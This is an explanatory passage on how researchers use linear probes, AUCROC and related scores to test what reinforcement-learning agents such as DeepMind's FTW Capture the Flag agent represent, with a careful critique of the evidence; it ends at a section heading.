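# Probing what game-playing reinforcement-learning agents represent: linear probes and single-neuron encodings

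## What does it mean to say that a game-playing agent knows something about its game?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to collect more reward in future. Programs trained this way play board games and video games well, some of them better than strong human players, although nobody told them the facts of the game in words. Researchers can still fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to such a program's internal activity and read off facts such as who is carrying a flag. They often describe a successful probe as evidence that the program "knows" the fact, though they usually mean something more modest than the word suggests.

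### The agent and its game

The learner in reinforcement learning is the agent, and the world it acts in is the environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which may be zero. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into a probability for each possible action. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

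Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A value function gives the expected return from a given situation. Many agents learn an estimate of it alongside the policy and use it to measure whether results were better or worse than expected.

The main example for this subject is FTW ("For The Win"), an agent that plays Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues built it at DeepMind and described it in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). Each of the two teams has a flag. A player scores by touching the opponents' flag, carrying it home and running into their own flag there. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they hold and are sent back to base. The team with more captures after five minutes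 wins.

The FTW agent receives a first-person image of 84 by 84 pixels fifteen times a second, or 4,500 times in a game. Each time, it chooses one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. Its rewards come from game events such as picking up a flag, and training also adjusts the weight given to each event. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away (under seven seconds of play) counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

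The agent does receive evidence about whether its teammate holds the flag. The screen displays flag status, and a teammate's pick-up is one of the events that can produce a reward, which the network receives as an input one step later. But this evidence arrives as pixels and a single number, both unlabelled, and training does not reward the agent for stating that its teammate has the flag.

### Memory and the hidden state

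A chess program can see the whole position, but a player in a first-person game sees only the part of the world it is facing, and the best action may depend on something no longer in view. Researchers call this setting partially observable. The agent's policy then has to depend on the history, meaning all observations and actions so far.

A belief is a compact substitute for the history of a game. It assigns a probability to each possible state of the game, given everything the agent has observed. Suppose an agent is playing Capture the Flag without the status display and assigns a probability of 0.3 to its teammate holding the flag. The agent enters the opponents' base and finds the flag's place empty. The place is certain to be empty if the teammate has the flag, and suppose it has a 0.2 chance of being empty otherwise. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that the teammate has the flag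 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.68. Once the agent leaves the base, only its memory preserves this conclusion.

Recurrent neural networks supply such a memory. At each step the network computes a new vector of numbers, its hidden state h, from the previous hidden state, the last action a and the new observation o:

hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The belief b follows a rule of the same form, bₜ = f(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether training pushes the network's rule towards the belief's, using small problems for which they could compute or approximate the correct belief. At intervals during training, they estimated the mutual information between hidden state and belief, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. It rose for the variables that matter for choosing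 good actions and fell for the irrelevant ones, and expected return was higher where the network reached higher mutual information. These problems are far simpler than a team shooter, but the results give a reason to search the hidden state for facts about the game, and to expect mainly those that bear on play.

The FTW agent has two long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a common type of recurrent network. One updates its hidden state at every step, and the other updates once every several steps. Jaderberg and colleagues' probes take both hidden states together as input.

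### Units and directions

Each position in the hidden state is a unit, or neuron, and the number there at a given moment is the unit's activation. If there are H units, the whole vector is a point in a space of H dimensions, and a game of Capture the Flag traces a path of 4,500 points through it. A game fact can correspond to a direction in this space. Here are invented activations of two units at four moments:

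| Teammate holds the flag? | Unit A | Unit B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Yes | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| No | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| No | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Neither unit is enough on its own to tell "yes" from "no", because 0.3 goes with "yes" and 0.5 with "no" in both columns. The sum of the two activations separates them in every case. Adding the activations amounts to measuring how far a point lies along the diagonal, which is the direction of the feature. With more units, we likewise multiply each activation by a weight, add the products, and check whether the total exceeds a threshold.

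Jaderberg and colleagues computed directions of this kind for the FTW agent by taking the average hidden state when a feature was true and subtracting the average when it was false. In the toy table this gives (0.3, 0.3), an arrow with equal parts of both units. This is a distributed code, in which many units encode the feature together. If one unit encoded the feature by itself, the arrow would lie along that unit's axis.

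*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), an analysis of networks that learn to predict sequences in games with hidden information, partly explains why a network might store facts as directions. It starts from the point that predictions about the next observation are linear in the belief, meaning that they are weighted sums of the probabilities of the possible states. The same holds for present facts. For example, the probability that a teammate holds the flag is the sum of the probabilities of all states in which the teammate holds it. If a network stores its belief in linear form, a linear readout of the fact must therefore exist. Whether a given network stores its belief this way is an empirical question. One favourable result comes from *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026), a study of networks that learn to simulate a game environment, where flexible non-linear probes differed from linear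 ones by at most 0.06 in score.

### Present, decodable, used

"The agent knows that its teammate holds the flag" can mean that the information is present in the agent's activations, that a linear probe can decode it, or that the agent uses it to act. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the next.

Presence is the weakest standard. It requires only that the activations be statistically related to the fact, meaning that their mutual information is above zero. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, showed why this is too little with the example of a photograph of a lion printed as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but no human could recognize the lion from it in time to run. Presence is also a poor standard for knowledge because processing never adds information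 about the input, so the raw pixels would "know" at least as much about what is on the screen as any skilled agent that processes them.

A fact is decodable if, in addition, a readout of some stated kind recovers it on moments that were not used to fit the readout. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines decodability relative to the representation, the family of readouts allowed, and the error tolerated. The choice of family matters. Suppose that two units are both on or both off whenever the teammate holds the flag, and that exactly one of them is on otherwise. The two activations together determine whether the teammate holds the flag, but no weighted sum of them with a single threshold separates the cases, so the feature is present but not linearly decodable.

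To say that an agent uses information is to make a causal claim, which a researcher can test by intervening. She changes the agent's hidden state along the direction for "my teammate holds the flag", leaves the game itself unchanged, and watches what the agent does. FTW agents went through a phase of following a teammate who carried the flag, so if an agent in that phase uses this information, the edit should make it start following. Because a large edit in any direction may disturb the agent's behaviour, *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which studies reinforcement-learning agents in tasks with a hidden state, compares each edit with one of equal size in a random direction. In that paper, "recovers the state" means that the state is linearly recoverable "and nothing more".

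A probe may decode a fact that the policy doesn't use, because the policy may rely on a correlated fact instead. For example, when a teammate holds the flag, the flag is missing from the opponents' base. A policy might respond only to the missing flag, while the hidden state also carries enough information about the teammate for a probe to succeed. Changing the teammate signal would then have no effect on play.

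A high probe score does not establish that a network uses the information the probe found. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties that probes had found in language models. High probe scores did not reliably predict large losses of performance after the removal. Probes do sometimes find information that a network uses. Giulianelli and colleagues had earlier used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, and the model then did better on examples that test whether subject and verb agree in number. A probe can also recover little from activations that affect a network's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes both kinds of mismatch in image networks that count objects. A probe could recover the count from final-layer activations that no longer affected the answer, while swapping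 activations in middle layers changed the answer even though a probe recovered little from them.

There are also steps between decodability and use. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on networks that control robots, calls a feature weakly decodable if a probe works on data like its training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works, without retraining, after a deliberate change to the inputs that determine the feature. To test a probe for whether a teammate has the flag, one would alter the scene so that the teammate drops it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the probe's output flips. A probe that relied on something that merely tends to accompany flag-carrying would probably fail.

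Philosophers tend to require still more. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and they can misrepresent it. The third criterion helps explain some of an agent's mistakes. Suppose an opponent tags a teammate out of the agent's sight and the flag drops, but the agent keeps escorting the teammate. If the agent's hidden state still lies on the "holds the flag" side of the probe's boundary, we can explain the blunder as a misrepresentation. A probe's score counts this moment as an error without distinguishing whether the probe decoded the hidden state incorrectly or the agent was mistaken about the game.

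### The working definition of knowledge

In writing on game-playing agents, "knowledge" usually means only linear decodability. Jaderberg and colleagues explicitly define an agent as having knowledge of a feature if logistic regression (a standard linear method for yes-or-no questions) on the agent's internal state models that feature accurately. Their supplement repeats the definition with the phrase "sufficient accuracy" and specifies the recurrent hidden state as the internal state. Neither version sets a threshold for accuracy, so in practice this knowledge comes in degrees, with a score for each feature. It can also concern the future, since one of the features is "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?", which in ordinary speech would be a forecast or an intention.

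Other groups have interpreted such scores the same way. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, a study of an agent for the team game Dota 2, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) cite the Capture the Flag work and write that the accuracy of linear classifiers on hidden states can quantify an agent's "understanding of the environment". This is useful shorthand if the reader remembers the definition behind it. That definition involves no intervention, so an agent can satisfy it for "my teammate holds the flag" without ever acting on the fact.

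The word "probe" for these classifiers comes from Alain and Bengio, who fitted them to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which take a reading without influencing what they measure. Belinkov traces the idea to 2015 work on language, in which researchers trained classifiers to predict grammatical and other properties from the vectors that represent words.

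Games suit probing unusually well because every example needs a correct label, and the game engine can supply one with almost no extra work. It already tracks every player and flag in order to run the game. In language research, the need for labels tends to limit probing to whatever people have already annotated. Jaderberg and colleagues could train their probes on 4.5 million game situations. Researchers must still choose in advance which facts to probe for, and a probe for whether a teammate is holding the flag will not reveal a fact that nobody thought to test.

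## How is a linear probe trained, and what does its AUCROC score measure?

To probe an agent, a researcher first records games it plays. At every time step, she saves the agent's hidden state h and uses the game engine's data to label each yes-or-no question about the game, with y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no. From the recording, she can also pair a hidden state with a label from a few steps earlier or later, as she would for "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" She then fits a separate probe for each question.

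### Fitting the probe

For a yes-or-no feature, the usual probe is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the hidden state's activations, b shifts it up or down, and the sigmoid function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. We can read p as the estimated probability that the feature is true. Training starts with arbitrary weights and corrects them by repeatedly adding a small multiple of (y − p)h to w. When the feature is true, this moves w in the direction of h, so similar hidden states get a higher p afterwards. When the feature is false, it moves w the other way.

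Training changes only w and b. The agent stays frozen, because otherwise the labels would train the agent as well as the probe. Training both can raise the score a lot. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) tested networks that compress each screen from 22 Atari games into 256 numbers. Probes on the best frozen network, which had learned from images alone, without any reward, reached a mean score of 0.68, where 1 is perfect. A network of the same design that learned from the labels together with its probes reached 0.82.

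Many game facts are rare. If a feature is true in 3% of moments, a probe can be right 97% of the time by keeping p low everywhere. Jaderberg and colleagues used balanced logistic regression, which normally gives the rarer class more weight in training. Here each positive moment would get a weight of 1/(2 × 0.03), or about 16.7, and each negative moment 1/(2 × 0.97), or about 0.52, which gives the two classes equal influence. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) instead selected equal numbers of positive and negative examples to probe the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. With either method, p is no longer a realistic probability. If a balanced probe for the 3% feature outputs 0.5, the feature has only about its usual 3% chance of being true.

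A probe with many weights can also fit chance patterns in its training data. Each layer of the AlphaZero network has 16,384 activations, and McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on at most 100,000 positions. They therefore added a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most weights to zero. They set the penalty's strength using separate positions that they had kept out of the fitting.

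### Testing on unseen games

The probe must be tested on moments that are not near-copies of its training data, and choosing test moments at random does not ensure this. The FTW agent acts fifteen times a second, so neighbouring hidden states are usually very similar and nearly always share a label. If a researcher randomly splits the moments into three equal groups, trains the probe on two and tests it on the third, about eight in nine test moments will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. The probe can then do well on the test even if it would fail in a new game.

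For example, a teammate might carry the flag for ten seconds while the agent crosses a corridor. This produces 150 moments with the same label and similar hidden states. A probe that has learned to detect the corridor will be right on the roughly 50 moments that land in the test group, even though the corridor has nothing to do with flags. Anand and colleagues removed duplicates from their test data, but this catches only identical frames.

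Jaderberg and colleagues used threefold cross-validation split by episode, where an episode is one complete game. They divided the games into three groups, trained the probe on two and tested it on the third, then repeated this until each group had been the test set once. Maps in Capture the Flag vary randomly from game to game, so a probe that depends on the peculiarities of one map will score badly. *When Does Reward Teach State?* also keeps episodes whole but splits them only once, using 70% for training and 30% for testing.

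The uncertainty in a probe's score depends more on the number of games than on the number of moments, because moments within a game are so alike. For example, the 4.5 million game situations in the Capture the Flag study equal the number of steps one player takes in 1,000 full games.

McGrath and colleagues removed repeated positions and split the rest at random rather than by game, so two positions from the same game can land on opposite sides of the split. They describe positions on successive moves as "strongly correlated". For concepts with a numerical value, the leak between the two sides is probably small, because they drew 160,000 positions from 100,000 games, or fewer than two per game on average. It could be larger for rare yes-or-no concepts, since finding enough positive examples may require taking many positions from the few games where the concept occurs.

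To follow an agent through training, researchers fit and score new probes at each checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training, because a unit's role may change as training continues. McGrath and colleagues used the same human games and fitting method for all checkpoints, so any change in score had to come from the network. If each checkpoint plays its own games instead, the score may also change because a stronger agent reaches different situations.

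### The ROC curve and its area

A probe outputs a number, and a threshold converts that number into a yes or a no. At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of positive moments that score above it, and the false positive rate is the share of negative moments that do. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. AUCROC, which many papers write as AUROC, is the area under this curve.

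Take seven test moments. The feature is true at three of them, which the probe scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and false at the other four, which it scores 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold past one score at a time gives the points of the curve:

| Threshold just below | Feature at that moment | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | True | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | False | 1/3 | 1/4 |
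| 0.7 | True | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | True | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | False | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | False | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | False | 1 | 1 |

The curve goes up at every positive moment and to the right at every negative one. Each step to the right adds a vertical strip 1/4 wide. The first strip is 1/3 high and the other three are 1 high, so the area under the curve is 1/12 + 9/12 = 10/12, or about 0.83.

Each strip belongs to one negative moment, and its height is the share of positive moments that score above that negative one. The area therefore equals the proportion of positive–negative pairs that the probe ranks correctly. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The positive moment at 0.9 outscores all four negatives, while those at 0.7 and 0.4 outscore three each, which makes 10 correct pairs out of 12. In general, if s⁺ is the score of a random positive moment and s⁻ that of a random negative one,

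AUCROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write AUCROC as one minus the average false positive rate, taking each positive moment's score in turn as the threshold. In the example, those rates are 0, 1/4 and 1/4, which average 1/6, so AUCROC is again 5/6, or 0.83.

Random guessing gives an AUCROC of 0.5. Some researchers prefer a scale on which guessing scores 0, and the usual conversion is 2 × AUCROC − 1. This turns 0.83 into 0.67, which is the share of correct pairs minus the share of wrong ones, (10 − 2)/12. The conversion never changes which of two probes scores higher, but it can make the difference between them look larger. For example, probes for whether both flags were lying loose away from their bases scored 0.91 on the FTW agent and 0.70 on a simpler baseline agent. After rescaling, the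 scores are 0.82 and 0.40, so the FTW agent's score is about twice the baseline's instead of 1.3 times.

Only the order of the scores affects AUCROC. Changing the bias b moves all scores up or down together, and the sigmoid σ preserves their order, so neither affects AUCROC. Class balancing affects it only if it changes the direction of the weight vector w. AUCROC is convenient for probing because the researcher doesn't have to choose a threshold for every feature.

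However, the two moments in a pair can come from different games. Suppose strong opponents hold the agent's flag 40% of the time, weak opponents hold it 10% of the time, and the data contain equal numbers of games against each. Suppose also that a probe detects only whether the opponents are strong, so it gives the same score throughout a game. Games against strong opponents supply 80% of the positive moments and 40% of the negative ones. A random pair is in the right order with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and tied with probability 0.44, so the AUCROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70, even though the probe's score does not indicate when the flag is gone within any one game. Testing on unseen games would not reveal this problem, because the probe can detect the strength of opponents there too. Computing the AUCROC separately for each game would reveal it, because the result would be 0.5.

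### Rare features

AUCROC does not depend on how common a feature is, although the chance that a given positive prediction is correct does. If we copied every negative moment ten times, the true-positive and false-positive rates would stay the same at each threshold, and so would the curve.

A probe for the feature that is true 3% of the time might have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. In 10,000 moments, the feature is true in 300, and the probe flags 270 of them. It also flags 970 of the 9,700 moments when the feature is false. The probe's precision, the share of flagged moments in which the feature is true, is therefore 270 out of 1,240, or about 22%. For a feature that is true half the time, the same two rates would give a precision of 90%. The AUCROC could be identical in both cases, and any ROC curve that includes these two rates has an area of at least 0.81.

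In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that ROC plots can mislead readers when negatives far outnumber positives, because people misinterpret specificity. Specificity is the share of negative moments that a classifier leaves unflagged. It is 90% here, so a reader might think that most alarms should be right. Saito and Rehmsmeier favour the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall (another name for the true positive rate).

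Many researchers have claimed that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a better score than AUCROC whenever positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues reject this claim, which they found in 424 papers, 167 of which cite no source for it. Their main argument is that AUCROC gives equal weight to every neighbouring pair ranked in the wrong order, while AUPRC gives more weight to pairs near the top of the ranking. Suppose a probe ranks five moments, from highest score to lowest, as negative, positive, negative, negative, positive. Two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, one at the top and one at the bottom. Correcting either pair raises AUCROC from 0.33 to 0.50. AUPRC, taken as the average of the precision at each positive moment, rises from 0.45 to 0.70 if we correct the top pair, but only to 0.50 if we correct the bottom pair.

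On this view, the choice of score should depend on which errors matter, and the rarity of positives alone is not enough to decide it. AUPRC suits searches where someone will act only on the highest-scoring results, such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUCROC for comparing models when nobody has a particular use in mind, and comparisons of an agent's checkpoints are usually of this kind. AUCROC is also easier to average over features. A probe that guesses has an AUPRC roughly equal to the feature's frequency, so an average of AUPRC scores would combine features for which guessing scores 0.03 with others for which it scores 0.50.

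Critics also say that AUCROC looks misleadingly high when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues reply that a score's level doesn't matter for comparing models, although they accept that it can cause problems when communicating results. Their reply works for comparing two checkpoints, but less well when someone cites an AUCROC of 0.9 as evidence that an agent knows a fact, because that claim depends on the score's level. For a rare feature, the reader also needs to know how often the feature is true and the probe's precision.

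### Accuracy, F1 and R²

Studies of other game-playing networks report different scores, and the same probe can look excellent on one and poor on another. Here are several of them for the probe that flags 1,240 of 10,000 moments, next to a probe that always outputs "no":

| Score | Calculation | Flagging probe | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers / all answers | 0.90 | 0.97 |
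| Accuracy above the majority rate | (accuracy − 0.97) / (1 − 0.97) | −2.33 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the accuracies on positives and on negatives | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Rescaled balanced accuracy | 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.35 | 0 |

The useless probe has the highest accuracy. *When Does Reward Teach State?* corrects for this by measuring how much of the gap between the majority rate and perfect accuracy a probe closes, and also reports balanced accuracy. This correction heavily penalizes the flagging probe, which raises many false alarms to catch rare positives. McGrath and colleagues report accuracy on equal numbers of positive and negative positions, rescaled so that guessing gives 0. Their score corresponds to the 0.80 in the table. It resembles a rescaled AUCROC but evaluates the probe at a single threshold,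 so the two can differ.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Anand and colleagues use it for variables with up to 256 possible values, such as the horizontal position of a ball. Their baseline, a classifier that always outputs the most common value in its training data, has a mean F1 of only 0.14 over the 22 games. An F1 of 0.5 on their tests is therefore far better than guessing, while an AUCROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

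For numerical features, such as the distance to a flag, the probe is usually a linear regression. It has the form w·h + b without the sigmoid, and the common score is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A probe that always outputs the mean gets an R² of 0, and a perfect probe gets 1. An R² of 0.75 means that the typical error is half the error from always guessing the mean, since √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. McGrath and colleagues say there is no clear threshold between 0 and 1 above which a concept counts as represented. They find a sharp rise in the score during training more convincing than any particular value.

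### Averaging over features

Jaderberg and colleagues probed for 200 features and summarised each stage of training by the average score. They describe this average as the percentage of game knowledge that is linearly decodable, which is easy to misread as the percentage of features the probes can decode. An average AUCROC of 0.80 could mean that every feature scores 0.80 and the probes decode none of them reliably. It could also mean that half the features score 1.0, which is perfect, and the other half score 0.6, which is little better than guessing. Rescaling turns both averages into 0.60. The published curve shows an "average scaled AUCROC" without a formula for the scaling, while the scores for single features are ordinary AUCROC percentages, so the two are not directly comparable.

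A network can have a higher average score than another and still score much lower on one variable, as the Atari results for Boxing show. One network was trained by contrastive predictive coding, in which a network learns to tell which later frame really follows an earlier one. Its F1 was 0.79 for the clock but between 0.04 and 0.19 for the four coordinates that locate the two boxers, and its average for the game was 0.29. Another network, trained to predict the pixels of the next frame, scored only 0.27 on the clock but between 0.42 and 0.54 on the boxers' coordinates, and its average was 0.44.

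Correlated features make an average harder to interpret. Suppose six of ten questions are about the status of a flag, in slightly different words, and an agent learns only that status. If its scores on those six questions rise from 0.5 to 1.0, the average rises by 0.30. If only one of the ten questions were about the flag, the average would rise by 0.05. Asking the same question about several nearby times has a similar effect, because a teammate who holds the flag now probably also held it a second ago.

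The average score also depends on which variables researchers list and how they weight them. Of the 35 variables that Anand and colleagues list for the game Breakout, 31 fall into a miscellaneous category, which includes whether each block is still in place. Only two describe the ball. In a plain average, the ball would have a weight of 2/35, or about 6%, even though a player must track it to avoid losing. Anand and colleagues average within categories first and then across them, which raises the ball's share to about a quarter. A researcher could also raise or lower the average for the same network by adding variables that are easy or hard to decode. Averages are most useful for comparing agents or checkpoints on one fixed list. An average of 0.8 in one game does not mean that the agent encodes more than an agent with 0.7 in another.

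## What did the Capture the Flag agent represent, and in what order did it learn it?

Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 FTW agents in parallel, each with its own neural network. The agents learned by playing two-against-two games with one another, and each trained for about 450,000 games, or two billion time steps. At intervals, the training program compared an agent with another in the population. If the agent was weaker, the program replaced its network and reward weights with the stronger agent's, and sometimes made small random changes to the reward weights. An agent's checkpoint after 200,000 games may therefore contain a network that was trained mostly as part of a different agent. An agent's apparent learning over time is partly the result of selection among the 30 agents.

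The timing of the agent's slow LSTM also matters for the probes. The LSTM updates once every 5 to 20 steps and keeps the same hidden state in between. The population search chose this interval along with the reward weights.

### Two hundred questions

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked each one at five time offsets, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. For each feature, they fitted a probe to the two hidden states together and scored it on unseen games. They probed the FTW agent at various points in its training. For comparison, they probed an FTW network with random, untrained weights and a simpler agent that had learned by playing against copies of itself.

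They describe the questions as covering the distant and recent past, the present and the future, but the span is only 20 frames, or about 1.3 seconds at the agent's 15 steps a second. The game runs at 60 frames a second and repeats each of the agent's actions for four frames, so if "frame" refers to the game's frames, the span is only a third of a second.

Many answers hardly change in 20 steps. If a teammate carries the flag for ten seconds (150 steps), then for the last 130 of those steps, the answer to whether a teammate has the flag is the same as it was 20 steps earlier. The study therefore tested far fewer than 200 separate facts.

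The short span also limits what we can learn from the questions about the future. The answer to "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" depends on whether the agent gets there within about a second, and its position and direction of movement settle most cases. A probe can therefore do well on this question even if the hidden state encodes only position and direction, and no plan. Raiman and colleagues described earlier linear probes of trained agents as assessments of the current state of the game, and designed their own study of Dota 2 to look further ahead.

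### The comparison with a self-play agent

Jaderberg and colleagues quote one result in their main text, for whether both flags are stray (lying loose away from their bases), with 91% AUCROC on the FTW agent and 70% on the self-play agent. They chose it to illustrate the broader finding that the FTW agent encodes facts about the past particularly well, so the 21-point gap is an example and not an average.

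The self-play agent differs from the FTW agent in several ways at once. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained two agents that lie between them, and tested all four on "fetch", a version of the game without opponents in which two copies of an agent bring home as many flags as they can:

| Agent | Training partners | Rewards | Recurrent network | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with shaped reward | Copies of itself | The game's default points | One LSTM | 9 |
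| Population with shaped reward | Population of 30 | The game's default points | One LSTM | 14 |
| FTW without the two clocks | Population of 30 | Adjusted during training | One LSTM | 23 |
| FTW | Population of 30 | Adjusted during training | Two LSTMs | 37 |

Each change improved play, so each may also have changed what the hidden state encodes. The published probe scores cover only the agents in the first and last rows, so the gap between them can't be attributed to any one change.

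Updating the two LSTMs at different rates could by itself make facts about the past easier to decode. The slow LSTM holds a hidden state computed up to 19 steps earlier, and the questions about the past reach back at most 20 frames. The probe therefore receives a snapshot from close to the time in question, along with the agent's current hidden state. The self-play agent's single LSTM changes its hidden state at every step, so it has to learn to preserve what happened a second ago. An untrained FTW network holds the same kind of snapshot, so its scores on past facts are the right baseline for testing this explanation.

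A probe on the FTW agent also takes two hidden states as input, while a probe on the self-play agent takes one. Extra units can raise a linear probe's score even if training never shaped them to represent the feature, because each may happen to correlate with it. With millions of examples, a probe can use many weak correlations without overfitting. A fairer comparison would give both probes the same number of units, or use only the FTW agent's fast hidden state.

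The agents' rewards also carry different information. Training can reward an agent for 13 kinds of event. The self-play agent receives the default points, which are zero for seven of these, including when an opponent picks up the flag and when the agent loses the flag because an opponent tagged the agent. FTW agents start with a non-zero weight on all 13, and the network takes its last reward as an input. So at some of the moments when a flag changes hands or falls to the ground, the FTW agent receives a reward that marks the event, while the self-play agent receives zero.

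Finally, the two agents may have been in different situations when the researchers probed them. Jaderberg and colleagues do not specify whose games supplied the 4.5 million situations, but they probably probed each agent on its own games. One player takes 4.5 million steps in 1,000 games, and for a separate analysis of behaviour, the researchers recorded exactly 1,000 games for each agent, in which two copies of it played two scripted opponents of medium skill.

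That could change the scores considerably. Suppose a probe for "both flags are stray" ranks a positive moment above one with both flags at home 98% of the time, but above one with a single stray flag only 70% of the time. If three quarters of the negative moments have both flags at home and the rest have one stray flag, the AUCROC is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.91. If the proportions are reversed, it is 0.77, although the agent represents the flags in the same way. This effect may have lowered the FTW agent's scores, since a stronger agent moves flags more often and produces more of the hard cases. Probing both agents on the same recorded games would remove the uncertainty.

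Given these differences, the comparison shows only that this fact was much easier to read from the FTW agent's hidden states than from the self-play agent's. Better learning may explain this, but so may the FTW agent's memory, which is designed to store recent snapshots.

### Flag status on the screen

If the on-screen display of flag status distinguishes a dropped flag from a carried one, the FTW agent can compute whether both flags are stray from a few pixels that are always in the same place. It would not need to remember the fight in which the carrier dropped the flag, or to infer anything from an empty flag stand.

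Some evidence suggests that the agent uses the display. Jaderberg and colleagues computed how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the agent's outputs. The agent's value estimate was sensitive to the sight of a flag, to other players and to the on-screen information. They also traced a unit that encodes whether an opponent is holding the flag. In one example, this unit was sensitive first to the opponent carrying the flag and then to both opponents. Once the carrier had lost the flag and the flag was back at base, the unit became sensitive to the on-screen information instead. This example shows that the display can affect units that encode facts about the flag, but not how often it does.

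Both agents saw the same display, so the display alone does not explain the gap between 91% and 70%. But because of the display, the gap could mean either that the FTW agent keeps better track of the game or only that it has learned to read small icons in an 84-by-84-pixel image more reliably.

A probe on the raw image would help distinguish these possibilities. It could easily read an icon in a fixed position but would struggle to find an opponent who may appear anywhere on the screen. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), which defines knowledge almost word for word as the Capture the Flag study does, makes a similar comparison. For 44 yes-or-no features of the current state of a football game, it compares logistic regression on the agent's raw observations with logistic regression on its hidden state. A higher score on the hidden state means the network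 has made the feature easier to read than it was in the input, and a lower score means the network has made it harder to read. A third probe, a small neural network trained on the hidden state, shows whether the hidden state contains information that a linear probe fails to extract.

The display shows flag status and a player's team and shield, so it affects Capture the Flag questions about these far more than others. It does not show whether the agent saw its teammate recently, and an agent whose teammate has left its view can only answer that from memory. Questions like this are better evidence of what the agent remembers than questions about flag status, although Jaderberg and colleagues quote the scores for flag status.

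### Clusters of similar situations

Each probe tests only one question, so Jaderberg and colleagues used t-SNE to view the hidden states as a whole. This method maps points from a space with many dimensions onto a flat plane, keeping close neighbours together where possible. Each point was the agent's hidden state at one moment of play. They coloured the points by flag status, by the type of room the agent was in, and by whether the agent was waiting to return to the game after an opponent had tagged it. Points of the same colour formed clusters. In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's announcement of the published work, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) took this to mean that the agent "represents similar high-level game states in a similar manner".

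The clusters provide evidence that the probe scores don't. A linear probe can succeed by finding one direction among hundreds, even if that direction accounts for little of the variation in the hidden states. t-SNE starts from the distances between whole hidden states and doesn't use the colours. If points with the same flag status still end up as neighbours, flag status probably accounts for a good share of the differences between hidden states.

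However, some clustering would appear in almost any recurrent network. A hidden state's nearest neighbours are often the states just before and after it, which nearly always have the same colour in the plot, so a cluster may be a single stretch of one game. An agent waiting to return to the game cannot move, so its view may hardly change. Paint colour also partly identifies the type of room, since in the indoor maps the red team's base is red, the blue team's is blue, corridors are yellow and empty rooms are grey.

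These objections also apply to the self-play agent, whose map was less orderly, especially for flag possession. Comparing the two maps is therefore more informative than looking at the FTW agent's map alone. The comparison is still made by eye, though, and the many differences between the two agents complicate it just as they complicate the probe scores.

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* also reports clusters of this kind. They correspond to combinations of facts such as whether the agent has fallen over, which player is closest to the ball and whether the ball is near the agent's own goal. As in Capture the Flag, the agent's next action depends on these facts.

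### The order in which knowledge appeared

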